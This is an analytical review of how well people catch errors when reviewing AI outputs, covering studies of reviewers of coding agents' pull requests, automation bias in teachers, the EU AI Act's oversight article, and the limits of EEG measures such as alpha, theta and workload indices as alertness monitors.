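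Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments (notes on particular lines of code) fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. The rise in approvals was clear only for GitHub Copilot, at 9.1 percentage points. The estimates for the other three agents that Yu and colleagues analysed separately (Devin, Codex and Cursor) were smaller and compatible with no change.

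Growing leniency toward all code can't explain the rise in approval of the agents' pull requests. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same repositories. Approval of the agents' requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% by July, while approval of human-written requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% by June. However, the comparison is between monthly averages and doesn't follow individual reviewers.

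However, Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. All four agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, it was rational for reviewers to approve more of it. Better agents would also produce the observed gap between AI and human code.

Yu and colleagues argue that improvement in the agents is not the whole explanation. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, and approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date. This evidence is inconclusive because size is a poor measure of quality, and reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate.

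They also treat the drop in comments as a sign of less inspection. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56). But people who find fewer problems have less to comment on, so better code would produce the same correlation. The breast-screening experts recalled about 30% fewer women by the end of a long session without detecting fewer cancers. A falling rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are missing more errors.

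The typical delay between a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The delay includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang looked for signs of habituation in the wording of the comments. The comments did not become less varied, less informative, less specific about the code or less likely to suggest an action. The study used the same 400 reviewers, so it is not an independent test.

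They then trained a classifier on numerical representations of the comments' meaning to guess whether five comments in a row came from the later half of a reviewer's record. It did slightly better than always guessing "later", with an F1 score of 0.74 compared with 0.71. F1 combines the share of later groups that were found with the share of "later" guesses that were right. Even a perfect score would show only that people's comments had changed over time, which could happen because the projects changed.

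### Alert people who accept wrong answers

Automation bias can appear on the first item. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to reconsider a suggested mark for a student's exercise. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out a fair mark by counting. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh in one version, where the student deserved an 8, and too lenient in the other, where the student deserved a 2. Each teacher was randomly told either that a colleague had given the mark or that an AI system had.

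In the harsh version, the teachers' own marks were off by an average of 1.39 points when the suggestion supposedly came from a colleague and 1.59 points when it supposedly came from AI. The average error was therefore about 14% larger with the AI label, or 22% larger after statistical adjustment. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

Time on task can't account for this result, because each teacher marked only one exercise. It is also unlikely that one group was sleepier, since the labels were assigned at random. The label changed how far teachers departed from a wrong mark even though they could see the evidence against it. Much of the deference had nothing to do with AI, though, since teachers were also well off the fair mark when they thought a colleague had suggested the 5.

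The reason the AI label had this effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers' views of the AI system's ability and responsibility. Yet on average the teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

People can also check actively and still miss the problem. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, although in 65 cases they did more than run the compulsory automatic check. In 23 cases their extra checks were generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases their checks produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what the evidence meant.

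In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. The smartwatch measures did not distinguish fixed defects from unfixed ones, and eye movements did not do so reliably. People who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, so a careful reviewer may look idle.

Advanced programmers also fixed more of the hidden defects than beginners did, 57% compared with about 17%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

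### Four causes of a missed error

A reviewer who knows enough to spot an error may still miss it because their attention has declined during the session, because their scrutiny has faded over weeks, because of automation bias, or because they decided to check less. These causes can combine, but a measure of alertness would detect some better than others.

A consumer headset is most likely to detect a decline in attention within a session. It might pick up drowsiness and some lapses as they happen, but probably not a shift to a stricter criterion for flagging errors. Working speed can also be a misleading sign of fading attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that attention may be waning if reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. But the breast-screening experts sped up by a quarter and detected as many cancers as before.

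Habituation is harder to detect. A habituated reviewer may be as awake in June as in January but read less closely. A headset that compares each reading with the start of the same shift would miss this, because the reviewer is already habituated when the shift starts. Comparing readings across months might show that the reviewer puts less effort into each item, but that could also mean the reviewer has become better at the job and needs less effort.

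With automation bias, people can look at contradicting evidence, think about it and still accept the machine's answer. A fully alert person can do this, so an alertness monitor would show normal alertness while the person let the error through. Tiredness might not make the bias worse, because people who know they are sleepy may check more carefully to compensate.

People can also choose to check less while they are alert. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, they were short of time or the AI had been doing well. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. This person was presumably awake and paying attention to YouTube rather than the code.

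Checking less can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models people who check less when they believe errors are rarer. In a simple model of this kind, a reviewer who spends s seconds on an item with an error finds it with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how quickly checking pays off. Let q be the error rate the reviewer expects, and suppose that missing an error is as bad as losing V seconds of working time. The expected cost of an item, in seconds, is

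s + qV·e^(−αs)

and the checking time that minimises it is

s = ln(αqV) / α

as long as αqV is greater than 1. Otherwise it isn't worth checking at all.

Suppose α is 0.025 and a missed error is as bad as losing 200 minutes (V = 12,000). With an error rate of 2%, the best checking time is 72 seconds per item, and the reviewer catches five of the six errors in a 300-item shift on average. If the AI improves and the error rate halves, the best time falls to 44 seconds, and the reviewer catches two of three errors. The hit rate drops from 83% to 67%, but one error gets through in both cases. If the reviewer wrongly believes that the AI has improved, they also spend 44 seconds per item, but two of the six errors get through.

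Whether a reviewer is right to check less depends on the AI's error rate, not on the reviewer's state of mind, and no headset records that error rate. The exact numbers depend on the assumed detection curve, and *Counting the Bandages* notes that the simple relation between error rate and checking time does not hold for other curves. The paper tests some of its predictions on AI reviewers, but those tests are not evidence about how people behave.

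Telling reviewers the true error rate could help show whether they check less by choice or through habituation. Those who deliberately checked less should check more once they learn that errors are more common than they thought, while those who had habituated might not. A visible failure may also restore scrutiny, but perhaps not for long. Participants in the coding experiment fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task without a defect came in between, and those 11 cases came from just six people.

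### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act says about automation bias

The EU's 2024 AI Act deals with automation bias in Article 14, on human oversight. The article applies to high-risk systems, which include many that evaluate students' learning or select job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output, and stop the system.

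They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The article calls this tendency automation bias and emphasizes systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Its wording is broader than the usual research definition because people can over-rely on a system even when they see no contradicting evidence, so it could also cover complacency and habituation.

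Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum detection rate for reviewers or require anyone to measure their alertness. A record showing that staff were awake would be weak evidence of whether they were over-relying on the system.

Awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance either. After participants in the coding experiment saw how their first solutions had performed, they fixed more defects, but their average confidence on tasks with hidden defects barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5). One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues was aware of not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem".

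The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, for example in law enforcement, an organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. A second reviewer protects well against lapses, because two people are unlikely to lose focus on the same item. It protects less well against automation bias, because both reviewers see the same suggested match and may defer to it for the same reason.

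## Which EEG measures change as attention declines, and what do they mean?

A reviewer's brain activity may differ between an attentive hour and an inattentive one. An EEG recording consists of voltages, often hundreds per second for each electrode. Software has to process these voltages before anyone can compare the two hours, and each processing step involves choices that can change the result.

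### From voltages to band power

Researchers usually filter the signal first. In *Don't think twice, it's all right?*, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023) recorded from 28 electrodes while students flew a simulated aircraft. They kept frequencies between 0.5 and 40 Hz, which removed slow drifts and much of the high-frequency noise, and they suppressed 50 Hz, the frequency of European mains electricity. Filtering can't remove all traces of blinks and muscle activity, because their frequencies overlap with those of interest.

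Independent component analysis removes many of the remaining artefacts. It splits the recording into components, each with its own pattern across the scalp. Researchers delete the components that look like blinks, muscle activity or heartbeats and recombine the rest. Hanzal and colleagues deleted about 27 of 64 components per person and left out seven of 41 volunteers because their recordings were too noisy. They also checked the signal by eye afterwards, which isn't practical for a monitor that has to report during a shift.

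Software then cuts the recording into short windows. Hamann and Carstengerdes used two-second windows that overlapped by half a second, so three minutes of flying gave about 120 windows. A two-second window can separate frequencies half a hertz apart. Longer windows can separate frequencies that are closer together, but they blur short lapses in attention.

For each window, a Fourier transform calculates how strong the signal is at each frequency. Power is the square of a wave's height, and alpha power is the average power from 8 to 12 Hz across many windows. Squaring magnifies any remaining artefacts. A blink ten times as tall as the surrounding brain waves has about a hundred times their power, so a few uncorrected blinks can dominate the average.

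The last step is to compare the result with the person's own baseline. Martínez-Pérez and colleagues used the percentage change:

change = 100 × (power now − power at baseline) / power at baseline

A single alpha cut-off for all reviewers could flag the wrong people. If one reviewer's alpha power rises from 4 to 8 units and another's from 12 to 16, the increases are 100% and 33%, but without a baseline the second reviewer would look less attentive all day. Yet the protocol *Studying neurocognitive systems for sustained attention in neurogeriatric patients* cites a study in which people with more alpha at rest sustained their attention better.

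The baseline has to be recorded under comparable conditions. Closing the eyes strengthens the alpha rhythm so much that someone who was drowsy while reading could appear alert when compared with a baseline recorded with closed eyes.

### Alpha rises with time, even when performance doesn't fall

Alpha power usually rises the longer a person works. In *Characterising time-on-task effects on oscillatory and aperiodic EEG components* (Kopčanová, Thut and colleagues, 2025), 36 people judged 900 times whether a character flashed on a screen was a letter or a digit. Alpha power rose over the five blocks, and the alpha rhythm slowed slightly. Power dropped sharply after each break, then quickly climbed again.

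People's accuracy improved after the first block and their responses became faster, so the rise in alpha is not clear evidence of fading attention. Trials with more alpha also tended to have faster responses, the reverse of what we would expect if alpha marked inattention. That relation disappeared when the researchers accounted for how late in the session each trial came. Alpha and speed were correlated because both had increased with time. A correlation between alpha and missed errors over a shift could arise in the same way.

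In Hanzal and colleagues' 45-minute experiment, alpha power before each digit and people's ratings of their fatigue and mind wandering all increased. But the increases in alpha did not correlate with the increases in either rating. With only 34 people, the study could easily have missed a weak correlation.

Some of the rise in alpha may have little to do with mental fatigue. Most of the studies in the review *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, which compared a tiring task with a control activity, found that mental fatigue did not alter alpha. In the experiment *Effect of mental fatigue on hand force production capacities*, 14 people did a demanding task and also watched a documentary, and alpha rose with time across the two activities. Studies without a control activity can't separate the effects of hard work from those of sitting in front of a screen.

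A common explanation is that alpha reflects inhibition, so brain areas that a person isn't using show more of it. Visual areas could therefore produce more alpha when a reviewer becomes drowsy, but also when the reviewer turns attention inward, either to plan dinner or to work out whether a dose makes sense. In Martínez-Pérez and colleagues' experiment, alpha at rest did not predict how steeply a student's accuracy fell, but it is only indirect evidence about alpha during a task.

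The link with drowsiness is more consistent. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026) compares EEG from 21 people with the share of time their eyes were closed. The EEG measure captured changes in each band over time instead of average power. The alpha measure rose with eye closure in all 21 people, and the theta measure did in 19. The average correlations were modest, at 0.32 for alpha and 0.35 for theta, and individual correlations for alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.79. Closing the eyes also produces alpha directly, so part of the alpha correlation may come from eye closure itself rather than drowsiness.

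Some researchers count alpha spindles, which are short bursts of alpha activity, instead of averaging power. Average power can rise because bursts are stronger or because they come more often, and a count separates the two. Kopčanová and colleagues did not count spindles, but about 64% of the trials without a detectable alpha peak before the character appeared came from the first half of the session, so alpha became more common with time as well as stronger. Spindles also show when alpha changes more precisely than an average over several minutes, but a burst could still come from either drowsiness or thought.

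### Theta rises with effort and with sleepiness

Theta power also tends to rise with time on task. There is good evidence linking higher theta to two nearly opposite states, mental effort and sleepiness. Frontal midline theta, strongest around Fz, increases when people do mental arithmetic or hold more items in memory. *Resting-state theta activity is linked to information content-specific coding levels* describes a theory in which it signals, after a surprising event, that the person needs to take deliberate control. Theta also increases when people have gone without sleep.

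*The Theta Paradox* (Snipes, Krugliakova and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of increase in the same 18 people. In one of six tasks, participants had to remember one, three or six unfamiliar symbols for four seconds. They did this once after a normal night's sleep and twice on a day after only four hours of sleep, the second time after about 20 hours awake.

After a normal night's sleep, theta rose when participants had to remember three symbols instead of one, with one peak at Fz and another at the back of the head. The researchers traced the frontal peak mainly to the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. Sleep deprivation raised theta in all the areas that responded to memory load and in many others, covering 38% of the brain volume analysed, compared with 21% for memory load. The two increases had different strongest sources, but they would be hard to tell apart with a few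 electrodes on the forehead.

Late on the day of sleep deprivation, the effect of memory load on theta disappeared because theta had risen most on the easy trials. Repetition could have contributed, since most people did the sessions in the same order. Even in rested people, theta was no higher with six symbols than with three. They scored barely above chance with six and may have stopped trying on some trials. A reviewer who gives up on an item that is too hard might therefore show no more theta than one who is coping with a moderately hard item.

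Snipes and colleagues suggest that the theta seen both when people concentrate on one thing and when they fall asleep comes from brain areas that the current activity doesn't need. This would help explain why theta appears in both states, but it wouldn't help a monitor tell them apart, because both leave some areas unused.

The exact frequency of theta activity may help distinguish focused attention from lapses. *Assessing the effects of an 8-week mindfulness training program on neural oscillations* found in an exploratory analysis that theta centred on about 6 Hz over the middle of the frontal area during focused meditation. During lapses, it was slower, at about 4 Hz, and further back. An index that averages everything from 4 to 8 Hz loses this distinction. The same difference may not separate focused reading from inattentive reading, so it would need to be tested there.

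Fluctuations in theta power may also indicate declining attention. In *Exploring the differences in neural oscillation mechanisms before and after sleep deprivation*, people whose theta power became more variable after sleep loss also slowed more on the Psychomotor Vigilance Test, with correlations of about 0.55 over frontal and central areas. Average theta power had a similar but less certain relation, and alpha and beta had none. The test measures arousal more than the ability to spot errors.

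Other studies have found no rise in theta, or even a fall. In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026), frontal theta was lower in the second of two drives, though the researchers had expected it to be higher. They suggest that switching from driving to a memory task and back made people more alert. In the experiment with the documentary, frontal theta rose while people watched the film but not while they did the demanding task, which is hard to explain if theta simply measures accumulated effort. Hanzal and colleagues found nothing notable in theta.

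Caffeine also complicates workplace monitoring. The review *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3* links caffeine's effects on theta to reduced sleepiness. A fall in theta after coffee may therefore reflect a real gain in alertness, but a monitor could misclassify it as a drop in mental effort.

### Beta has no consistent direction

Some studies in Ismail and Karwowski's review found more beta over the back and sides of the head as people tired, contrary to other major findings. This also conflicts with the engagement index, which assumes that beta reflects active thinking and so should fall as attention declines. One proposed explanation is that people produce more beta when they struggle to stay alert. If so, a rise could mean that a reviewer is managing to stay alert or that they are close to losing attention.

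In Kopčanová and colleagues' experiment, beta rose steadily but less steeply than alpha. The rise might have been partly a by-product of alpha. Brain waves are not perfect sine waves, so one that repeats ten times a second also produces power at 20 Hz, inside the beta range.

Hanzal and colleagues found two patterns of beta activity after each digit. The pattern over frontal and central areas differed between young and older adults, and the young adults responded faster but made more errors. The pattern over frontal and parietal areas changed when the researchers offered half the participants a chance to win £50 for the best performance. Beta therefore varied with strategy and motivation in people whose performance had not declined.

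Electrical activity from the forehead and jaw muscles also overlaps with the beta band, so a reviewer who frowns at a difficult paragraph can raise measured beta without any change in the brain's beta activity.

### The P300 needs a precise moment to measure from

An event-related potential (ERP) is the EEG response to an event, unlike band power, which describes a stretch of time. The best-known ERP component is the P300, a positive wave that appears roughly 300 milliseconds or more after an event and is larger when the event is rare and matters to the task. The N1, a negative wave after about 100 milliseconds, reflects earlier sensory processing, and the N200 comes between them. Researchers use these waves to work out whether attention to an event was already reduced during early sensory processing or only when the person had to evaluate it.

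The P300 seems well suited to showing whether a reviewer noticed an error, but it is small compared with ongoing brain activity, so researchers average many responses. If the P300 is 5 microvolts high and the background varies by 10 microvolts, the uncertainty in the average after N events is 10/√N microvolts. With a hundred events, the uncertainty is 1 microvolt. With only the six serious errors in a 300-item shift, it is about 4 microvolts, almost as large as the P300 itself.

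Averaging also requires knowing when each event happened. An image in a laboratory task appears at a known millisecond, but a reviewer could read a wrong dose in a paragraph at any time. An eye tracker could record when the reviewer's gaze reaches the dose, but the reviewer might need several more seconds, or have to check another document, to realise that it is wrong.

A system could instead play occasional tones and measure the response to them. The timing would be exact, but a weak response might come from someone too absorbed in reading to pay attention to the tones.

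Even laboratory results are inconsistent. Ismail and Karwowski cite three studies in which the N1 became smaller with time on task. In one study the P300 became smaller and slightly later, but in another neither the N1 nor the P300 changed. Matthews, Kustubayeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual differences in brain attention networks* that ERPs generally shrink over time, but they find it difficult to link this to the decline in performance.

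### Activity without a rhythm

EEG contains power at every frequency even when no rhythm is present. The power of this aperiodic activity falls as frequency f rises, roughly as 1/f^χ, where a larger exponent χ means a steeper fall. True alpha or theta rhythms appear as bumps on top of this slope. Ordinary band power includes both the bump and the slope beneath it.

A change in the slope can therefore look like a change in rhythms. In a recording with no rhythms and an exponent of 1.0, average theta power (4–8 Hz) is about 3.5 times average beta power (13–30 Hz). If the exponent rises to 1.2, the ratio becomes 4.5. Someone who saw only the ratio might conclude that theta rhythms had strengthened or beta rhythms had weakened.

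Donoghue, Dominguez and Voytek (2020), in *Electrophysiological Frequency Band Ratio Measures Conflate Periodic and Aperiodic Neural Activity*, tested this with recordings from 111 children and adults resting with their eyes closed. The θ/β ratio depended far more on the aperiodic exponent (a correlation of 0.77) than on the strength of the theta or beta rhythm. The θ/α ratio mostly reflected alpha (−0.89), and changes in the ratio within the same person from one block to the next also followed alpha (−0.71). Alpha is especially strong with closed eyes, so its influence may be weaker in someone who is reading.

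Kopčanová and colleagues separated the rhythms from the slope of the spectrum and found that only the rhythms changed with time on task, so the rise in alpha in their experiment was a real change in the alpha rhythm. Few ready-made scores can be checked this way, because a ratio alone doesn't show which part of the spectrum changed.

Connectivity measures how closely the signals from different parts of the head vary together. One theory is that theta rhythms coordinate the activity of distant brain areas, though Snipes and colleagues describe the evidence in humans as mixed. Connectivity is easy to overestimate because the signal from a single source in the brain reaches several electrodes. Two electrodes can therefore record similar signals even if the areas beneath them do not communicate.

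### Three indices from the same bands

Researchers combine bands in the hope that an index will be more sensitive than any one band. Three indices are common:

engagement index = β / (α + θ)

load index = θ / α

fatigue index = (θ + α) / β

Hamann and Carstengerdes trace the origins of the three indices. Pope and colleagues introduced the engagement index in 1995 to decide when an automated system should hand work back to its operator. They chose it from several candidates using data from six people, and averaged each band over four sites in the middle and towards the back of the head (Cz, Pz, P3 and P4). The load index normally takes theta from Fz and alpha from Pz. Brookhuis and de Waard proposed the fatigue index for drivers in 1993, using Pz and Oz. When it uses the same electrodes and frequency ranges as the engagement index, it is the reciprocal of that index and adds no information.

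Suppose a reviewer starts the shift with a theta power of 6, an alpha power of 4 and a beta power of 3, in arbitrary units. To keep the example simple, the same values go into all three formulas. Later the reviewer is in one of two states:

| | Start | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta (θ) | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Alpha (α) | 4 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Beta (β) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Engagement, β/(α+θ) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
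| Load, θ/α | 1.5 | 0.88 | 2.0 |
| Fatigue, (θ+α)/β | 3.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |

The engagement index falls by about a third in state A and a quarter in state B, which suggests that the reviewer has disengaged in both. The load index falls in state A but rises in state B, which suggests that the reviewer is working harder in state B. Both indices summarize the band powers correctly, but their implications for state B conflict because more theta lowers the engagement index and raises the load index.

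The load index also can't show whether a reviewer is tired or working well. In state A, alpha has doubled, which could mean the reviewer is tired or has looked away from the screen to think. In state B, theta has risen by half, which could mean the reviewer is concentrating on a difficult medical summary or getting sleepy. To tell these possibilities apart, a supervisor would need other information, such as how hard the item was or whether the reviewer had slept.

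Artefacts can also hide a change. If the reviewer in state A clenches their jaw and this raises measured beta from 3 to 4.5, the engagement index returns to 0.30. The screen would show full engagement although alpha was still twice its starting level.

### Which indices fall when people miss more?

*Diagnostic Monitoring Of Vigilance Decrement Using EEG Workload Indices* (Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews, 2012) compared the indices on a task in which detection did decline. For 40 minutes, 92 students at a university in Kazakhstan watched a simulated air traffic control display for two aircraft on a collision course. Each ten-minute block had 400 images, shown for 80 milliseconds each. Ten of them showed a collision course and another ten showed the word "look" in Russian.

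The researchers told half the students that a collision course would probably follow the word within five images, which was true nine times out of ten. They told the other half to ignore the word. The cue made the task easier, so a good measure of attention should have changed both with the cue and over time.

The sizes below are partial eta squared, the share of the variation that an effect explains after setting the other effects aside:

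| Measure | Change over 40 minutes | Difference with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Collision courses detected | Fell (0.111) | Higher (0.095) |
| Lower alpha, 8–10.9 Hz | Rose (0.158) | Lower (0.047) |
| Upper alpha, 11–13.9 Hz | No clear change | None |
| Load, θ/α | Fell (0.035) | Higher (0.044) |
| Frontal theta | Small change (0.034) | Lower, but only in the last ten minutes |
| Engagement, β/(α+θ) | No clear change | Higher, but only in the last ten minutes |

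Lower alpha best tracked the decline as people detected fewer targets. The engagement index, designed to detect fading attention, did not change consistently. The researchers expected the load index to rise as the task became more of a strain, but it was highest early on and in the easier condition. A simple explanation is that alpha, the index's denominator, increased. On average, the students moved towards state A in the example above.

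The paper's results include a small effect of time on frontal theta, but according to its discussion there was none. The prediction in its introduction was that lower alpha would fall. It rose instead, and the rise is treated in the discussion as support for the hypothesis. Other research had already linked high alpha to poor attention, so the finding is plausible, but it's weaker evidence than a result that matched a clear prediction.

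The match between alpha and detection over time is also weak evidence that the two are linked. Anything that rises steadily for 40 minutes will mirror a decline over the same period, and in Kopčanová and colleagues' experiment alpha rose while performance improved. The effect of the cue is better evidence because it comes from comparing students at the same stage of the task. Those with the cue detected more targets and had less alpha, even though their reported energy fell more during the session. But the cue also changed the task, so the difference in alpha may reflect what the students were doing more than how attentive they were.

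Two later papers repeat the finding but don't independently confirm it. *Use of EEG Workload Indices for Diagnostic Monitoring of Vigilance Decrement* (Kamzanova, Kustubayeva and Matthews, 2014) describes the same design with 92 participants and recommends lower alpha for this task. *EEG Indices of Task Engagement* (Kamzanova, Matthews and Kustubayeva, 2015) mentions 100 students but gives the same test statistics as in 2012, to three decimal places.

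Hamann and Carstengerdes tested workload and fatigue in separate groups of students. In a flight simulator, the students corrected the aircraft's altitude while entering headings, either immediately or from memory up to three commands later. The workload group of 35 did every level of difficulty in about 45 minutes, and the fatigue group of 31 did one fairly easy level for about 90 minutes.

As the memory task became harder, the load index rose substantially (0.32), but frontal theta by itself rose more (0.41) and distinguished more of the levels. The engagement index did not change. The load index also rose slightly during the long session (0.08), so an increase could mean either a harder task or a longer one. In Kamzanova and colleagues' experiment, the load index fell with time.

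During the long flight, the engagement index fell after the first block of about three minutes, then stayed roughly level for the rest of the session. Hamann and Carstengerdes suspect that the students were still learning the task at the start. A monitor that used those first minutes as its baseline would have shown reduced engagement for almost the whole session.

The results also depended on which frequencies counted as theta. Hamann and Carstengerdes calculated the load index from the same students' data, first with theta at 6–7 Hz and then with the more common 4–8 Hz. With the wider band, the effect of difficulty shrank from 0.32 to 0.18, and the index distinguished two pairs of difficulty levels instead of four.

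These conflicts are typical of the field. Mehrabi and Kim (2022), in *Physiological Measurements of Vigilance*, describe earlier findings on physiological changes and the vigilance decrement as inconsistent, and Hemmerich and colleagues see no unambiguous neural correlates of the decrement. Hamann and Carstengerdes recommend validating a measure on the task it will be used for and, if possible, tailoring it to each person. The researchers who developed the load index chose the electrodes and frequency ranges that worked best for each participant, but most later studies have used one formula for everyone.

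It is hard to predict which way the indices would move in a reviewer of AI outputs. Checking a long summary against its source requires holding information in memory, as the flight task did, and could raise θ/α by increasing theta. Reviewing a run of short, correct items is more like watching for rare collisions and could lower θ/α by increasing alpha. Designers of an alarm based on θ/α would first have to record reviewers' EEG during both kinds of work, with errors planted among the items, to find out whether a rise or a fall should trigger it.

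## What has EEG shown in people who supervise automated systems or work with AI?

The EEG experiment on automation that most resembles reviewing AI outputs had 18 people judge an automated pilot's decisions. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022) describes the task. Participants watched a radar display of an aircraft flying towards an obstacle. The simulator announced whether the aircraft would turn left or right, and the picture froze. After a second, participants could click "Correct" or "Error", with no time limit, to judge whether the turn would avoid other obstacles. The flight then resumed, and a message told them whether the turn had worked. Each person judged 300 decisions over two days, of which 120 (40%) were wrong.

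Participants judged 97.6% of the decisions correctly. Their EEG, recorded with a 64-electrode cap, showed higher theta power after wrong decisions than after correct ones, from about 160 to 450 milliseconds after the simulator announced the turn. Between about 530 and 610 milliseconds, the voltage across the whole scalp was less positive after wrong decisions. Somon and colleagues had predicted more theta after errors, but at midline sites, where they did not find the increase. They had also predicted a larger positive wave after errors, but found a smaller one.

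The analysis excluded the decisions that participants misjudged, about seven per person. The difference therefore comes only from errors that participants caught, and it doesn't show whether overlooked errors also affect the EEG.

### Brain responses weakened but accuracy did not

Somon and colleagues also compared the first third of each day's session with the last third. In the last third, theta power was lower during the first 440 milliseconds after a decision, mainly when the decision was wrong. Low-alpha power (8–10 Hz) was also lower over roughly the same period. From 460 to 750 milliseconds, alpha power was higher in the last third, but only after correct decisions.

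Over the session, participants' average sleepiness rating rose from 3.7 to 6.0 on a nine-point scale, and their boredom rating rose from 4.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Their accuracy did not change significantly.

Somon and colleagues suggest that the weaker response could mean people were unable to monitor the automation properly, or that they may have needed less effort once they had learned how the simulator behaved. The second explanation fits the unchanged accuracy better, although the task was so easy that people could have lost attention without losing accuracy. Theta power was significantly higher after wrong decisions than after correct ones early in the session, but not by the end. An EEG monitor that flagged a missed error whenever the theta response was weak would have raised false alarms about people who were still catching nearly every error.

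These results are hard to apply to rare errors. When four decisions in ten are wrong, people expect errors and have little reason to become reluctant to report them. Participants also got a break after every 25 decisions, or about every 12 minutes, and Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a break. The message after each decision also helped, because feedback can reduce the decline in detection, but reviewers of AI outputs seldom learn within seconds whether they were right.

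Somon and colleagues chose the high error rate because they needed enough errors to average. At a 2% error rate, a person would have to judge 6,000 decisions to see 120 errors, which would take about 50 hours at the experiment's pace. They defend the choice by citing a virtual-reality study by Pezzetta and colleagues, in which brain responses to errors still appeared when an avatar made errors 70% of the time. This reasonably supports the claim that brains respond to errors whether or not they are rare, but it doesn't show how attention holds up when errors almost never occur.

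### Watching a car drive itself

In *Mind the road*, Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people in two one-hour sessions on a dark road in a driving simulator. Participants steered in one session, and in the other they monitored the car without a break while it steered itself. In both sessions, a parked car appeared every four to six seconds, and participants had to press a button if it stuck out into the lane. About one in eight of the parked cars did.

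Each participant wore two EEG systems at once, a standard cap with 24 electrodes and a flexible strip of ten electrodes stuck to the skin around the ear and the side of the face. Both used conductive gel, so the strip is not equivalent to a dry consumer headset. Scanlon and colleagues combined signals from the strip to approximate those at scalp positions such as P4, over the right parietal lobe.

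Alpha, theta and beta power all rose during the hour, and all three were higher when the car steered itself. The percentages below convert the study's decibel values into changes in power:

| Measure | First to last ten minutes | Automated compared with manual |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, cap | +36% | +55% |
| Alpha, strip | +26% | +33% |
| Theta, cap | +29% | +14% |
| Theta, strip | +20% | +30% |
| Beta, cap | +16% | +17% |
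| Beta, strip | +18% | +31% |

The two systems' group averages agree well. The strip's theta and beta figures exclude six of the 27 people with usable recordings because the forehead channel was too noisy or came loose.

Detection did not decline as these changes occurred. People responded correctly to about 99% of the parked cars in both sessions, and their response times showed no clear trend. Each car stayed in view for 3.5 seconds, which probably made the task too easy. Scanlon and colleagues modelled the task on experiments by Greenlee and colleagues. In one version of those earlier experiments, each car appeared for only 200 milliseconds, and people detected fewer hazards as time went on. Alpha can therefore rise by about a third while detection stays nearly perfect, and whether detection suffers may depend more on the task than on alpha.

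Steering got worse in the manual session, where the typical distance from the centre of the lane grew from 53 to 62 centimetres. Scanlon and colleagues emphasise that the EEG changed first. Alpha and theta recorded with the cap were significantly higher by the second ten-minute block, while steering was not significantly worse until the fifth. They conclude that EEG could detect falling vigilance earlier than behaviour does. But a measure can reach statistical significance sooner because it is less noisy, or because it reflects something harmless, such as people settling into their seats. To show that EEG gives an early warning, researchers would have to find that the drivers whose alpha rose early were the ones who later steered badly.

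In the study, people with more beta and theta at the forehead tended to weave more when steering (correlations of 0.62 and 0.59), while the correlation for alpha was weaker and not significant (0.36). These correlations compare people with one another, so they can't be used to tell when a person weaved. The forehead channel is also close to the eyes and brow muscles, and Scanlon and colleagues accept that eye movements may have contributed to the theta.

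Time on task can't explain the difference between automated and manual driving, but factors besides attention may have contributed. While the car steered itself, people's eyes were more closed, which raises alpha directly, and their hands were idle.

### How alpha can rise and fall at once

Alpha rose over the hour in the driving experiment, but it fell in the half-second after each decision in the experiment with the automated pilot. The two results may not conflict, because the researchers measured different things. Scanlon and colleagues measured ongoing power, averaged over ten minutes. Somon and colleagues measured event-related power, which is the change in power after an event compared with a baseline before it. They expressed this change in decibels:

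change = 10 × log₁₀(power after the event / baseline power)

Suppose a person's alpha power is 4 units before a decision and 6 units after it, a change of 1.8 decibels. An hour later, it is 6 units before a decision and 7 units after it, a change of 0.7 decibels. Event-related alpha, which is this change, has fallen by more than half, even though both measurements are higher than they were an hour earlier. The same arithmetic could explain why theta rose in one experiment and fell in the other.

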